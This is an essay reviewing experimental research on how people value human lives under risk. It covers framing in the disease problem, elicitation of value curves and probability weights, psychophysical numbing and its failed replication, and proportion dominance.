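The standard disease problem compares 23.8% with 47.5%, which come from different rows. Other pairings across rows can widen the gap to 71 points (11.3% against 82.3%) or reverse the effect (62.0% under the gain wording against 20.7% under the loss wording).

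Within a row, only the words for the outcomes change. People gambled more under the loss wording in all nine rows, and the difference was statistically significant in seven.

The rows in which the gamble mentions both parts make it possible to divide up the standard gap of about 24 points. Changing the verb while the sure option keeps mentioning the same part adds 2 points if that is the good part and 12 if it is the bad part, or 7 on average. Changing the part while keeping the verb adds 11 points under the gain wording and 22 under the loss wording, or about 17 on average. **Roughly 70% of the standard effect in this experiment came from which part of the sure outcome people read about, and 30% from the choice between "saved" and "die".**

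A gap of 10 percentage points remained when both options were described completely. It was statistically significant in three of the four problems, and whichever option was listed first. Earlier studies, including Mandel's, had found no effect with complete descriptions, but in most of them fewer than 100 people read those descriptions. If the true shares are 25% and 35%, an experiment that asks 100 people one question each will detect the difference only about one time in five.

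### Which explanations survive

In Mandel and Tombu's explicated valence account, people prefer the option whose description sounds better. DeKay scores a description +1 if it mentions only the good part, −1 if it mentions only the bad part and 0 if it mentions both. In the standard wordings, the gamble always scores 0, while the sure option scores +1 in the gain wording and −1 in the loss wording. The account therefore predicts the usual majorities without using value curves, and it also fits DeKay's table well. The "at least" hypothesis can produce the same scores, so people's choices under these wordings cannot easily distinguish the two accounts.

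Neither account, in its simple form, predicts any effect when the descriptions match. The versions of fuzzy-trace theory that DeKay tested don't predict one for complete descriptions either. He removed the discrepancy by assuming that "400 people will not be saved" sounds milder than "no people will be saved". With the second phrase scored at −1, the best-fitting score for the first was −0.23. With that adjustment, the account predicts an effect for matched descriptions about 39% as large as the standard one, which is close to 10 points out of 24. DeKay had not preregistered this version, and he chose the adjustment to fit his data, but this version also predicted the 2024 results better than the other versions of the account and of fuzzy-trace theory.

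Prospect theory fits these results less well. It has no rule for which part of an outcome people read about, and that had the larger influence. It could still explain the remaining 10-point shift, since "saved" and "die" might set different reference points even in a complete description. But 65% of choices under the complete loss wording favoured the sure option, so although choices shifted, there was no sign of the risk seeking that prospect theory predicts for losses.

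Better evidence for reference points comes from experiments that don't use words. *Risky choice framing by experience* (Kühberger, 2021) describes an experiment in which 14 starlings learned to expect either one food pellet or seven. They then chose between four pellets for certain and an even chance of two or six. Both options would be gains for the first group and losses for the second. Kühberger reports that the birds' choices depended on the reference point much as human choices do. So reference dependence may well be real, although the disease problem is a poor way to measure it, and choices about food pellets are very different from decisions about human lives.

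The experiments leave a mixed explanation. People respond to how good or bad the stated parts of the options sound, some also read the stated numbers as minimums, and a smaller effect of the verb remains after experimenters control for both. Mandel still objects to calling the result a framing effect when readers may not take the options to be equivalent. Mandel (2022) argues in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference* that no conclusion about people's rationality follows in such cases.

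### Whether any wording is neutral

One way to seek a neutral answer is to state deaths and survivors together. In 2001, James Druckman told participants that under the sure option "400 people will die and 200 people will be saved", and described the gamble in the same way. Rheinberger and Treich report that 43% chose the sure option, compared with 68.1% under his gain wording and 22.8% under his loss wording.

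The 43% isn't necessarily people's real attitude, even though it is near the midpoint of the other two figures, 20 to 25 points from each. Complete wordings can also produce different results: 75% of people chose the sure option under one of DeKay's complete wordings and 65% under the other. Different participants and problems may explain why these shares are so much higher than Druckman's, but they can't explain why the two shares differ from each other, because DeKay assigned people to the wordings within a single experiment.

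In 1983, Baruch Fischhoff studied how people would describe the problem to themselves. According to Rheinberger and Treich, he presumed that the natural way to present such problems is to emphasise the loss of life, and he varied the number of deaths (from 100 to 100,000) and their probability. At least 70% of participants took the gamble in every version.

Fischhoff's percentages don't show whether people think of these problems as losses when left to themselves. A person who gambles may have been thinking about deaths, or may be risk seeking about lives however the problem is worded, and the choice looks the same either way. If most people did think first of deaths, that would be some reason to treat the loss wording as the default. But it would only show that the loss wording is typical, and that wording would still leave out the survivors.

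Some experimenters have tried having participants learn about the options from experience instead of a description. Participants press buttons or turn over cards, see results such as "200 people saved", and choose once they have seen enough. Kühberger reviews three such studies of the disease problem and finds that their results disagree. The framing effect shrank in one, disappeared only for losses in another (though the combined data still showed it), and reversed in the third. The results shown to participants still had to be worded in terms of either people saved or people dying.

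Kühberger would prefer to show the fate of one person at a time. He argues that this makes the two options indistinguishable, and that the sure option only looks sure because its description leaves out each person's risk. This is true for any one person if chance decides who lives, but the options still differ in whether people live and die together. Showing one person at a time removes this difference from the description, and it is what a risk attitude toward lives is about.

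Responses to the disease problem can also change when the wording stays the same. Rheinberger and Treich describe an experiment by Olivola and Sagara (2009) in which people who had first seen different sets of death tolls responded differently to the problem.

A complete wording leaves readers less room to disagree about the facts, but no experiment has yet found a neutral one. An experimenter who wants to know how people feel about risk to lives could use both complete wordings and report the range between the results.

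## Experiments that measure a value curve for lives

Even with a complete wording, a certainty equivalent doesn't tell us whether a person cares less about each further life or dislikes the risk.

Take again the person who would give up a one-in-three chance of saving 600 people for 150 certain survivors. If v is the value curve, with v(0) = 0, and w is the weight on that chance, then

v(150) = w × v(600)

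One equation cannot determine both unknowns. If the person weights the chance accurately and the curve has the form N^b, then b must be 0.79. If the person values lives linearly, the weight w must be 0.25. Many combinations in between fit just as well.

These two fits give the same result for the gamble but different results for choices without risk. With the exponent of 0.79, saving 600 people for certain is worth 1.73 times as much as saving 300, while with linear value it is worth twice as much. The difference would matter to an official deciding whether to double a budget to save twice as many people.

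The experimenter has to keep the probability fixed and change the numbers of lives, because asking about other probabilities doesn't help when nobody survives in the worse outcome.

### The trade-off method

In *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, Wakker and Deneffe (1996) proposed a way to recover the value curve without knowing the probability weights. In their method, a person compares two gambles instead of a gamble and a sure thing.

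In an invented example, rescuers don't know whether a mountain pass is open. Plan A will save 100 people if it is open and 36 if it is closed. Plan B will save more than 100 if the pass is open but 16 if it is closed. How many people would plan B have to save with the pass open for the two plans to be equally good?

Suppose the answer is 144. The experimenter then raises plan A's 100 to 144, keeps the 36 and the 16 the same, and asks again. If the next answer is 196, that becomes plan A's new number, and so on. The resulting sequence might be 100, 144, 196, 256, 324.

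If w is the weight on the pass being open, the first answer means that

w × v(144) + (1 − w) × v(16) = w × v(100) + (1 − w) × v(36)

which rearranges to

w × [v(144) − v(100)] = (1 − w) × [v(36) − v(16)]

The second answer gives the same equation with v(196) − v(144) in the first bracket. The right-hand side hasn't changed, so

v(196) − v(144) = v(144) − v(100)

The weight has cancelled. Every step in the chain is worth the same to this person, because each one exactly makes up for saving 16 people instead of 36 when the pass is closed. The steps contain 44, 52, 60 and 68 lives, so it takes more and more lives to add the same amount of value, and the curve is concave. (These answers come from a square-root curve: the square roots of the five numbers are 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18.)

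The experimenter doesn't have to say how likely the pass is to be open. The weight only has to be above zero and the same in every question. The method is valid under expected utility and Buchak's rule, and also under prospect theory if the person sees the outcomes as all gains or all losses.

The next table shows how three people would answer if the pass had an even chance of being open.

| Value curve | Weight on the even chance | Chain of answers | Lives per step |
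|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 0.50 | 100, 144, 196, 256, 324 | 44, 52, 60, 68 |
| Square root | 0.40 | 100, 169, 256, 361, 484 | 69, 87, 105, 123 |
| Linear | 0.25, from r(p) = p² | 100, 160, 220, 280, 340 | 60, 60, 60, 60 |

The linear chooser and the square-root chooser with accurate weights place the same value on the 600-person gamble, but their answers differ visibly here because only the linear chooser's steps stay equal. If the square-root chooser underweights the even chance, the steps get longer, but the answers still lie on a square-root curve.

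The method's main weakness is that each question uses the previous answer, so a mistake in one answer affects the later ones. If the square-root chooser with accurate weights mistakenly says 160 instead of 144, the next answer will be about 215 even without another mistake. The steps are then 60 and 55, which suggests a convex curve. The questions are also harder than ones that compare a gamble with a sure outcome. Many experimenters therefore ask for certainty equivalents instead and estimate the curve and the weights together, which requires them to assume a formula for the curve.

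### Numbers of lives and public money

Kemel and Paraschiv (2015) took this second approach in *Decisions about Human Lives*. They wanted to know whether people take risks with lives the way they do with money, as cost-benefit analysis assumes when it converts deaths into money. Participants in a laboratory answered matching hypothetical questions about human lives and about public money.

For gambles with only gains or only losses, the computer searched for the certainty equivalent. When the gamble was an even chance of 100 or nothing, it first offered 50 for certain, then offered 25 to participants who had accepted and 75 to those who had refused. After five or six such choices, the computer had narrowed the answer to within 5 units, and participants then checked the whole list of choices and could correct it. Other gambles could either save or lose lives. In one practice question, participants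 faced an even chance of saving 20 people or losing some other number, and the computer searched for the loss that would offset the 20 saved.

Measuring loss aversion, the extra steepness of the value curve for losses, requires these mixed gambles. Loss aversion plays no part in the disease problem, but it matters for a policy that might either save lives or cause deaths, such as a vaccine that prevents a fatal disease but occasionally kills. Someone who values lives linearly, gives equal weight to equally likely outcomes and counts losses double would accept a 50% chance of saving 20 people only if the other outcome were at most 10 deaths.

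Kemel and Paraschiv fitted prospect theory with an exponential value curve and let its parameters vary from person to person. People treated lives and money differently mainly when losses were involved, and they were more loss averse about lives. Kemel and Paraschiv also emphasise differences in how people weighted probabilities, but not in the curvature of the value curve.

The direction of the weighting difference is less clear. Their 2015 conference abstract reports that the weighting curve for losses was higher for lives than for money, while the 2018 journal version reports that it was lower. The direction matters because it can change which option a person chooses. Suppose someone who values lives linearly must choose between 50 certain deaths and an even chance of 100 deaths. If the person gives that chance a weight of 0.55, the gamble is as bad as 55 certain deaths, and they will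 accept the 50 deaths to avoid it. With a weight of 0.45, the gamble is only as bad as 45 certain deaths, and they will take it. The journal version is later and probably more reliable, and it implies that weighting makes people more willing to gamble over losses of lives than over losses of money.

### Rescue missions

*Eliciting Public Risk Preferences in Emergency Situations* (2018), a study in *Decision Analysis*, also found that people give too little weight to the chance of deaths. It describes two sets of experiments on hypothetical rescues. In the first, participants chose between two ways of rescuing people from fires, air crashes and accidents at sea, and tended to choose the riskier one.

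Expected utility theory can explain this only with a curve on which each further death matters less than the one before. If people value lives this way, they should be less willing to make an effort to save one more person when many others are already in danger. The experimenters found no significant decline in willingness. A decline too small for them to detect is still possible, but the result does not support the curve that expected utility theory requires.

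The second set of experiments measured the value curve and the probability weights separately. For most participants, the curve bent the other way, with each further death worse than the one before. That shape on its own would make people risk averse. But most participants also treated the probability of the bad outcome as lower than it was, whether that probability was small or large, which made the gambles look better.

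An invented example shows how the two can combine. Let the harm of d deaths be d^1.2, and compare 10 certain deaths with an even chance of 20:

Sure option: 10^1.2 = 15.8

Gamble, with a weight of 0.50: 0.50 × 20^1.2 = 18.2

Gamble, with a weight of 0.40: 0.40 × 20^1.2 = 14.6

A person who cares more about the twentieth death than about the first avoids the gamble with an accurate weight but takes it with a weight of 0.40.

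The usual pattern for money is quite different. Booij, van Praag and van de Kuilen (2009), in *A Parametric Analysis of Prospect Theory's Functionals for the General Population*, measured both the value curve and the probability weights in a representative sample of 1,935 people and found that each additional loss of money mattered less. In prospect theory, people also normally give low probabilities too much weight, whereas *Eliciting Public Risk Preferences in Emergency Situations* reports that most people gave low probabilities of a bad outcome too little. One possible reason is that people imagining a rescue feel they ought to try to save everyone, which will appear as optimism about the odds in a model with only a curve and weights.

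### Years of one's own life

Much of the careful measurement in this area concerns how long people themselves will live rather than how many people survive. A person may value the thirtieth extra year of life less than the first because it is far away or because they expect to be frail by then. Neither reason applies to the thirtieth person rescued from a fire. These experiments are still useful here because they show how much of a measured risk attitude comes from the value curve and how much from something else.

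Wakker and Deneffe tried their method on 54 students and young doctors, and kept the answers of 41. Participants imagined that they had one of two diseases and had to choose an operation before knowing which disease it was. The chain started at 6 years of life. The table below shows its average values next to the certainty equivalents that the same people gave for even chances. The last column shows what the answers would be if each year counted the same.

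| Share of the value between 6 and 31.5 years | Trade-off method | Certainty equivalents | Linear value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 11.3 years | 10.1 years | 12.4 years |
| One half | 17.0 years | 15.2 years | 18.8 years |
| Three quarters | 23.1 years | 21.4 years | 25.1 years |

If these people had followed expected utility theory, the two methods would have agreed. Instead, the certainty equivalents were significantly lower. At the halfway point, the curve accounts for the drop from 18.8 to 17.0 years, and some other aversion to the gamble accounts for the drop from 17.0 to 15.2. **So roughly half of the risk aversion in these answers came from the value curve.**

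The value curve explains almost none of the risk aversion when a different question is used to measure it. Twenty of the participants compared getting the first step of their chain for certain with a gamble between the longest lifespan in the chain and 6 years. They stated what chance of the longest lifespan would make the two options equally good. The average answer was 53.5%, whereas linear value implies about 21% and the curve from the trade-off method implies 25%.

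In a parallel experiment about money, the trade-off method gave a similarly shaped curve, and the certainty equivalents did not differ significantly from it. Wakker and Deneffe conclude that people were more risk averse about years of life because they departed further from expected utility, not because their value curve was more curved.

Attema, Brouwer and L'haridon (2013), in *Prospect theory in the health domain*, estimated the value curve and the probability weights together. They analyzed answers from 73 business students in Rotterdam, who were asked to imagine having 30 more years to live in full health. The students chose between a drug that would add a fixed number of years and one that would add more or fewer, depending on a fair coin toss. Matching questions involved losing years. For an even chance of gaining 20 years or none, the median certainty equivalent was a gain of 8.5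 years. For an even chance of losing 20 years or none, it was a loss of 13 years. Students were risk averse in both cases, although prospect theory usually predicts risk seeking for losses.

For gains, the median value curve was close to linear and the weight on a probability of one half was 0.46. Attema and colleagues therefore attribute the risk aversion mainly to weighting, which is somewhat too strong. With their median estimates (and years rescaled so that 20 counts as 1, which reproduces the students' answers), the weight alone would lower the certainty equivalent from 10 years to 9.2, and the slight curve alone would lower it to 9.4. Together they lower it to 8.6, so the curve accounts for over two fifths of the reduction. Students also differed widely around these medians, with 42 having concave curves for gains and about 30 having convex ones.

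For losses, the weight was 0.49, which is not significantly different from one half, and the curve was clearly concave. Each additional year lost seems to be worse than the one before, which makes sense when a loss of 20 years leaves only 10. Attema and colleagues also consider discounting, or caring less about distant years, but they doubt that it explains the result because discounting should have bent the curve for gains more than the curve for losses.

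They then fitted two simpler models to the same answers. Rank-dependent utility weights probabilities as Buchak's rule does but has no reference point, so it treats losing years as simply having fewer of them. Expected utility has neither probability weighting nor a reference point.

| Model | Value curve | Weight on one half |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Strongly concave | 0.50 by assumption |
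| Rank-dependent utility | Less concave | 0.44 |
| Prospect theory, gains | Almost linear | 0.46 |
| Prospect theory, losses | Concave | 0.49 |

Every row is based on the same answers. Prospect theory fitted them better than either rival theory for all but one student, even after a statistical adjustment for its extra parameters. But the result also depends on the formula used for the value curve. Attema and colleagues note that a power curve fits about as well as their exponential one and implies a weight further below one half.

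They estimated loss aversion for people's own lifespans at 1.18, which is lower than in most studies of money. Kemel and Paraschiv, by contrast, found more loss aversion for lives than for money. This is a good reason not to use estimates about people's own lifespans in place of estimates about numbers of lives.

### Stating a value and making a choice

Attema and colleagues used only even chances, so they could not test whether risk attitudes change with probability. According to prospect theory, people should be risk averse about likely gains and unlikely losses, and risk seeking about unlikely gains and likely losses. This fourfold pattern is a useful test because a concave curve cannot produce it. If the worse outcome is immediate death, a concave curve makes people risk averse about gains at every probability.

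Oliver (2018), in *Your money and your life*, tested the pattern with 60 people, mostly postgraduates. In one question, a treatment offered a 90% chance of 36 more months of life and otherwise death within days. Participants stated the fewest guaranteed months they would accept instead. Other questions used chances from 10% to 90% and lifespans of 180 and 480 months, and each had a counterpart about losing months. A few weeks before or after, the same people chose between each gamble and a guaranteed number of months equal to its average, which was 32.4 for the gamble above.

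The table shows how many people's answers matched each theory on all four questions with chances of 90% and 10%. The standard theory here, expected utility with a concave curve, predicts risk aversion every time.

| Months at stake | Prospect theory, stated values | Prospect theory, choices | Standard theory, stated values | Standard theory, choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 59% | 33% | 6% | 15% |
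| 180 | 41% | 12% | 10% | 30% |
| 480 | 36% | 10% | 2% | 33% |

Prospect theory did far better than the standard theory when people stated values, but when they made choices, the standard theory did better for the two longer lifespans, and prospect theory's 10% and 12% are not far above the 6% that random answers would produce. Part of the change is an artefact, because Oliver left risk-neutral answers out of the stated values, while in the direct choices even a risk-neutral person had to pick one option.

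The difference between stated values and direct choices is especially clear for gains of 180 months. In stated values, 77% of people were risk averse about a 90% chance and only 25% about a 10% chance, which looks like strong probability weighting. In direct choices, the figures were 72% and 74%, with no sign of such weighting.

Oliver suggests that people who have to answer in months start from the largest number of months in the question and adjust too little for the low chance of getting it. The answer format then makes a 10% chance look overweighted. This is less of a problem for Attema and colleagues and for Kemel and Paraschiv, who built their certainty equivalents from a series of choices. Attema and colleagues used only even chances. At those odds, about 70% of Oliver's participants chose the safe option for both gains and losses, which is consistent with what Attema and colleagues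 found.

### A curved value or an attitude to risk

Together, these experiments count against treating risk aversion about lives as a direct measure of how much less people value each additional life. An analyst who assumes expected utility has to attribute the whole risk attitude to the shape of the value curve. For years of life, this makes the curve look much more bent than it does when the analyst allows for probability weighting. Booij and colleagues found the same for money. In the rescue experiments, assuming expected utility even made the curve bend the wrong way.

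The curve may still not be straight. Wakker and Deneffe used a method that removes the effect of probability weighting and found clear curvature, with only nine of their 41 participants valuing years linearly. But curvature in the value of one's own years has ordinary causes that don't apply to numbers of other people, so the rough half-and-half split may not apply to them either. Only two main studies cover numbers of lives, and both find the notable departures in how people treat probabilities or losses.

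Choosing a model is difficult even with good data. Harrison and Swarthout, in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, fitted several models to choices about real money and found that rank-dependent utility described people best. Most participants judged outcomes by how much money they would end up with, even when an outcome was described as a loss. Attema and colleagues found that people judged years of life as gains or losses from a reference point. The disease problem gives some evidence that people also use a reference point for numbers of lives, although incomplete descriptions of the options cause much of the effect.

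A stronger test would ask the same people to complete a trade-off chain about numbers of lives and to state certainty equivalents for the same numbers, under both a complete gain wording and a complete loss wording. If the steps in the chain stayed equal while the certainty equivalents fell below the gambles' average outcomes, people would be valuing lives equally and disliking the risk. Researchers could also remove the gamble and ask what saving different numbers of people is worth, since probability weighting cannot affect an answer about a certain outcome.

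## Rating and funding experiments on the share and the number of lives saved

In rating and funding experiments, people read that a programme will save a given number of lives, then rate it, decide whether to pay for it, or choose between it and another programme. The experimenter varies the number of people saved, the number in danger, or both. Because the programmes involve no gamble, a dislike of risk can't be the reason if the value people place on them doesn't rise linearly with the number of lives saved.

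In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) studied psychophysical numbing, the tendency to value saving a fixed number of lives less when more people are at risk. Proportion dominance is a related tendency to prefer saving a larger share of a group even when this saves fewer people.

Numbing could have two causes, with different consequences for risk. One is that people may measure outcomes in deaths, on a curve that flattens as the number rises, as in prospect theory. On a square-root curve, cutting deaths from 2,000 to 1,000 is worth 13.1 units, while cutting them from 99,000 to 98,000 is worth 1.6. The same curve would make people gamble when the options involve deaths.

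People might instead respond to the share of the group that a programme saves, which need not affect their attitude to risk. An official who values programmes in proportion to that share is indifferent in the disease problem, because saving a third of the group is worth as much as a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. The official departs from risk neutrality over the number of lives saved only when the options concern groups of different sizes. Suppose the choice is between saving 90 of 100 people in one town for certain and an even chance of saving all 1,000 people in another. The official picks the 90, because 0.9 is more than 0.5. Although the official doesn't mind risk, this choice looks extremely risk averse, because the gamble would save 500 people on average.

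A study by Summers and others gives some direct evidence of a curve. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues report that, in this study, people's impressions of the size of a war grew with the number of deaths raised to the power 0.32. At that exponent, a war with nine times as many deaths seems about twice as large. (Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues write "about three times", but that would require an exponent of 0.5.) When people read the same losses as deaths per day, the exponent was 0.99, which is almost a straight line. Also, people were judging how large a war was, which is not quite the same as judging how bad the deaths were.

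### The refugee camps

In their first experiment, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked 54 students in a statistics course to act as officials of a small developing country. Two of the four programmes they considered would bring clean water to Rwandan refugees with cholera, and each would save 4,500 lives. One served a camp of 11,000 people and the other a camp of 250,000. The other two programmes dealt with unemployment and bad roads at home. The students compared each camp's programme with the domestic ones, but never compared the two camps' programmes with each other.

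On a scale from −6 to +6, the average preference was +0.45 for the programme in the small camp and −0.20 for the one in the large camp. When asked directly on the last page where it was better to save lives, about 44% of the students said the smaller camp, 14% said the larger one and 42% had no preference.

Only one student mentioned that scarce water could start a riot in a crowded camp, which would be a sensible reason to favour a small one. The risk of survivors catching cholera again would be another, but of the seven students who mentioned contagion, several used it to argue for the larger camp.

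Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated the first experiment three times and found the opposite result each time, with people preferring to save 4,500 lives in the camp of 250,000. They also repeated a second experiment, about water-purification planes, twice. Across the five repeats, they recruited 4,799 people in the United States and Britain.

They measured the effect with partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that camp size accounts for after setting aside the other factors in the analysis.

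| Experiment | Original | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| First (4,500 lives) | 0.14, favouring the small camp | 0.06, 0.21 and 0.13, all favouring the large camp |
| Second (1,500 lives) | 0.55, favouring the small camp | 0.62 and 0.24, both favouring the small camp |

The original estimate for the first experiment was very imprecise (90% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.28). Three much larger samples with consistent results should count for far more than 54 students. **So the well-known claim that people would rather save 4,500 lives out of 11,000 than out of 250,000 is probably wrong, at least when they judge each programme against unrelated ones.** FORRT's entry on *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* in an online atlas of replications lists no other attempt to repeat the work.

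### The water-purification planes

In the second experiment, which did replicate, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues told 162 students that a country could send a plane whose equipment would keep about 1,500 disease victims alive each day. The students rated, from 0 to 8, the benefit of sending it to camps of different sizes and said whether they would send it. The average rating was 6.46 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. Students chose to send the plane to small camps 93% of the time and to large camps 59% of the time.

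When asked afterwards, 17% of the students wrongly thought the plane would save substantially more lives in the smaller camps, so Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues left them out of these figures. They kept the 23% who thought it would save more in the larger camps, a mistake that should have worked against the result.

Ziano and colleagues discuss possible reasons for the conflict between the two experiments, including whether people see programmes alone or together, what they compare them with, how much they know about the crisis, and whether they put their own country first. Another possible reason is the wording. In the first experiment, the descriptions gave the number of lives and the size of the camp, so readers had to work out the share themselves. In the second, the introduction gave the figure of 1,500 lives, while each scenario stated percentages. The plane would raise the share of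 water needs met from 5% to 50% in a small camp, but only from 5% to 7% in a large one, so readers who simply rated the number in front of them would have favoured the small camp.

The comparison with domestic programmes may also have mattered. A camp of 250,000 refugees sounds like a bigger emergency than one of 11,000, so it may seem a better reason to spend money abroad instead of on roads. The original students answered in 1994, when Rwanda was constantly in the news, and may not have needed the camp's size to judge how serious the crisis was. These conjectures fit the direction of both results.

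Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues also varied how much help a camp was already getting before the plane arrived, which offers a way to separate the two causes of numbing. In a small camp, the plane could raise the needs met from 5% to 50% or from 50% to 95%. In a large one, it could raise them from 5% to 7% or from 93% to 95%. The share of victims saved is the same at either stage, so the stage won't matter to someone who looks only at shares. It will matter a lot to someone with a flattening curve over deaths, since the later aid brings deaths close to zero.

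Students rated the later aid higher, at 5.73 against 5.27, but this difference was less than a quarter of the difference in ratings between small and large camps. Taken literally, the percentages imply that about 3,300 people needed clean water in a small camp and 75,000 in a large one. Both a square-root curve and the much gentler curve with an exponent of 0.88 then predict that the stage should matter about 70% as much as the size of the camp. In the yes-or-no decisions, the stage made no significant difference. Ratings need not be proportional to value, so this is a rough test, but it suggests that students were mostly responding to the share.

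The plane's reliability had surprisingly little influence on ratings. Reducing its chance of working from 100% to 60% cut the expected number of survivors from 1,500 to 900 but lowered the average rating by only 0.34 points. Moving the plane to a larger camp lowered the average rating by 1.92 points, even though the number of survivors stayed the same.

### Whether a high share signals an effective programme

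Someone who favours a high share could be making a reasonable guess that a programme that saves everyone at risk is well designed, and that one that saves a tiny fraction might not work at all.

This objection came up in a study of why people will spend a great deal to rescue one known person, such as a toddler trapped in a well, but much less to prevent one anonymous death. *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) tested four possible reasons: that we know vivid details about the victim, that the death is certain without a rescue, that the danger has already struck, and that the victim is the whole group at risk, so a rescue saves 100% of it.

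To test the last reason, they described a road safety programme that would save 25 people a year. In one version, these were all the people who died each year at a particular interchange, and in the other they were 25 of the 50,000 who died each year on American roads. Of 86 people who rated both versions at different points in a questionnaire, 51% rated the interchange version higher and 15% rated it lower. Vivid details made no reliable difference.

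Jenni and Loewenstein acknowledged that readers might find saving 25 of 25 more believable or cheaper. They therefore ran a second study in which the project stayed the same. Barriers and a footbridge would end pedestrian deaths at one intersection in Pittsburgh, where two pedestrians had died in each of the past three years. Only the comparison group varied, with the two deaths presented as 2 of the 4 at that intersection, 2 of 112 in the region, or 2 of 1,700 in the state.

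Each of 121 visitors to an airport saw one version and gave the project a priority from 1 to 10. Relative to each person's own average answer, the project's average priority was +0.66 when the comparison was 4 deaths, +0.19 when it was 112 and −0.25 when it was 1,700. The priority therefore still fell by nearly one point between the smallest and largest numbers of deaths when the programme's effectiveness was fixed. The evidence for this effect is only moderate, with a p-value just under 0.06, although the test did not take into account that the three averages fell in the predicted order.

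Even here, a careful reader could have had a reason to respond to the comparison group. The question asked for the project's priority relative to other traffic projects, and the figure of 1,700 deaths across the state is also a reminder that the money could do good elsewhere. Treating the share as important in itself is much harder to defend. Jenni and Loewenstein point out that one can choose almost any reference group for a hazard. A disease that kills everyone in a vulnerable tenth of the population also kills a tenth of the whole population, and it would be odd to care more about it under the first description. They make a partial exception for groups such as a family or a small town, where people might reasonably mind more if the deaths were concentrated in one such group.

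They concluded that the identifiable victim effect may be due entirely to the share of people at risk who are saved. This conclusion now seems less important because the effect itself looks small. A 2016 meta-analysis of 41 results by Lee and Feeley found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and people's willingness to help.

Jenni and Loewenstein tested whether people give certain deaths more weight than uncertain ones. They described a batch of contaminated yogurt that would kill exactly ten buyers unless someone found them, and a yogurt with an allergen that would kill ten on average. When people rated the two cases separately, 30% gave the certain deaths more weight and 7% gave them less. When others compared the cases directly, 29% gave the certain deaths more weight and 21% gave them less, which is not a significant difference. In the second study, a hazard that killed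 about 100 children a year got similar ratings whether the yearly toll had ranged from 92 to 110 or from 34 to 168.

### Seeing the options side by side

Shares may matter so much when people rate one option at a time because shares are easy to judge. *"If I look at the mass I will never act"* (Slovic, 2007) describes an experiment in which separate groups of students rated their support for new airport safety equipment. Equipment that would save 98% of 150 people at risk got more support than equipment that would save 150 people. Even equipment that would save 85% of 150, or about 128 people, got more support. Without a point of comparison, it is hard to tell whether 150 lives is a lot, but 98% is clearly close to the maximum.

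If this is right, the preference should weaken when people can compare the numbers. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues tested this in a third experiment, in which 165 students acted as the head of a charity. The students first stated the minimum number of lives a treatment would have to save each year to merit $10 million. They did this for diseases that killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people a year, each on its own page.

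About 65% required a treatment to save more lives when the disease was more common. Their median minimum rose from 9,000 lives for the rarest disease to 60,000 and then 100,000 for the most common. At those minimums, the charity would pay about $1,100 per life for the rarest disease and $100 for the most common. Another 28% gave the same number each time, with a median of only 100 lives, or $100,000 per life. Some of the first group may have assumed that a good treatment for a common disease should save many people, and set their minimums accordingly.

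The same students then saw that the three treatments would save 10,000 lives out of 15,000, 15,000 out of 160,000, and 20,000 out of 290,000. More than 60% now ranked the treatments by the number of lives saved, and only 16% ranked them by the share. The reported figures, including 34% for other orders, add up to 110%, so at least one of them is wrong. The shift could have happened because the students could now compare the treatments directly or because they had learned how many lives each one would save.

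*Proportion Dominance* (Bartels, 2006) kept the information the same. It described emergencies, such as an anthrax attack on a city, to 44 students. When they saw one programme at a time, their average support on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.88 for saving 225 of 300 people and 0.76 for saving 230 of 920. When they saw both programmes together, and could tell that the second saved five more people, 48% of their answers still favoured the first.

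That is much higher than 16%, but giving up the chance to save five extra people out of 230 is also a much smaller sacrifice than giving up half the lives. Mata (2016), in *Proportion dominance in valuing lives*, varied the sacrifice within one experiment. He asked 100 students to choose, for example, between rescuing all 10 people in a small burning house and rescuing some of the 100 people in a large one. Some of his problems were about animals. The table orders these side-by-side comparisons by the sacrifice that the high-share option requires.

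| Source | High-share option | Alternative | Extra lives with the alternative | Favoured the high share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jenni and Loewenstein | 25 of 25 | 25 of 50,000 | None | 51% |
| Mata | 10 of 10 | 10 of 100 | None | 62% |
| Bartels | 225 of 300 | 230 of 920 | 2% | 48% |
| Mata | 10 of 10 | 11 of 100 | 10% | 35% |
| Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues | 10,000 of 15,000 | 20,000 of 290,000 | 100% | 16% |

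In the first row, another 41% called the two programmes equally important and 7% favoured the larger group. Seeing both programmes together therefore did not change Jenni and Loewenstein's result, perhaps because preferring the interchange did not mean saving fewer lives.

The rows come from different people and formats, but the preference for saving a larger share mostly weakens as it means saving fewer lives, as we'd expect if people give some weight to the share saved and more to the number. Bartels reports that in 1997 Jonathan Baron varied the number saved and the number at risk separately, and found that both the share and the number saved influenced people's responses.

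A simple formula shows how little weight the share needs. Let a programme that saves N people, who make up a share s of those at risk, be worth

N × s^k

where k = 0 means that only the number counts. Someone will prefer 225 of 300 to 230 of 920 if k is above 0.02. Preferring 10 of 10 to 11 of 100 takes a k above 0.04, and preferring 10,000 of 15,000 to 20,000 of 290,000 takes a k above 0.31. A person with k = 0.1 values saving 225 of 300 at 219 and saving 230 of 920 at 200, so this person lets five more people die. But the same person values the treatment for the most common disease at about 15,300 and the treatment for the rarest at 9,600, and so picks the one that saves more lives.

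Bartels's problem is therefore very good at detecting whether people give any weight to shares, but it measures that weight poorly. Some people might use the share as little more than a tie-breaker between two numbers that look nearly the same.

When Bartels asked his participants to reflect, most agreed that nobody should give up lives to save a larger share. In his first study, those who described themselves as more analytical than intuitive also showed less proportion dominance in side-by-side choices (a correlation of −0.37), though not in separate ratings. Mata found that students who chose the option that saved a higher share but one fewer life tended to answer faster. When both options saved the same number of people, speed was not significantly related to choices.

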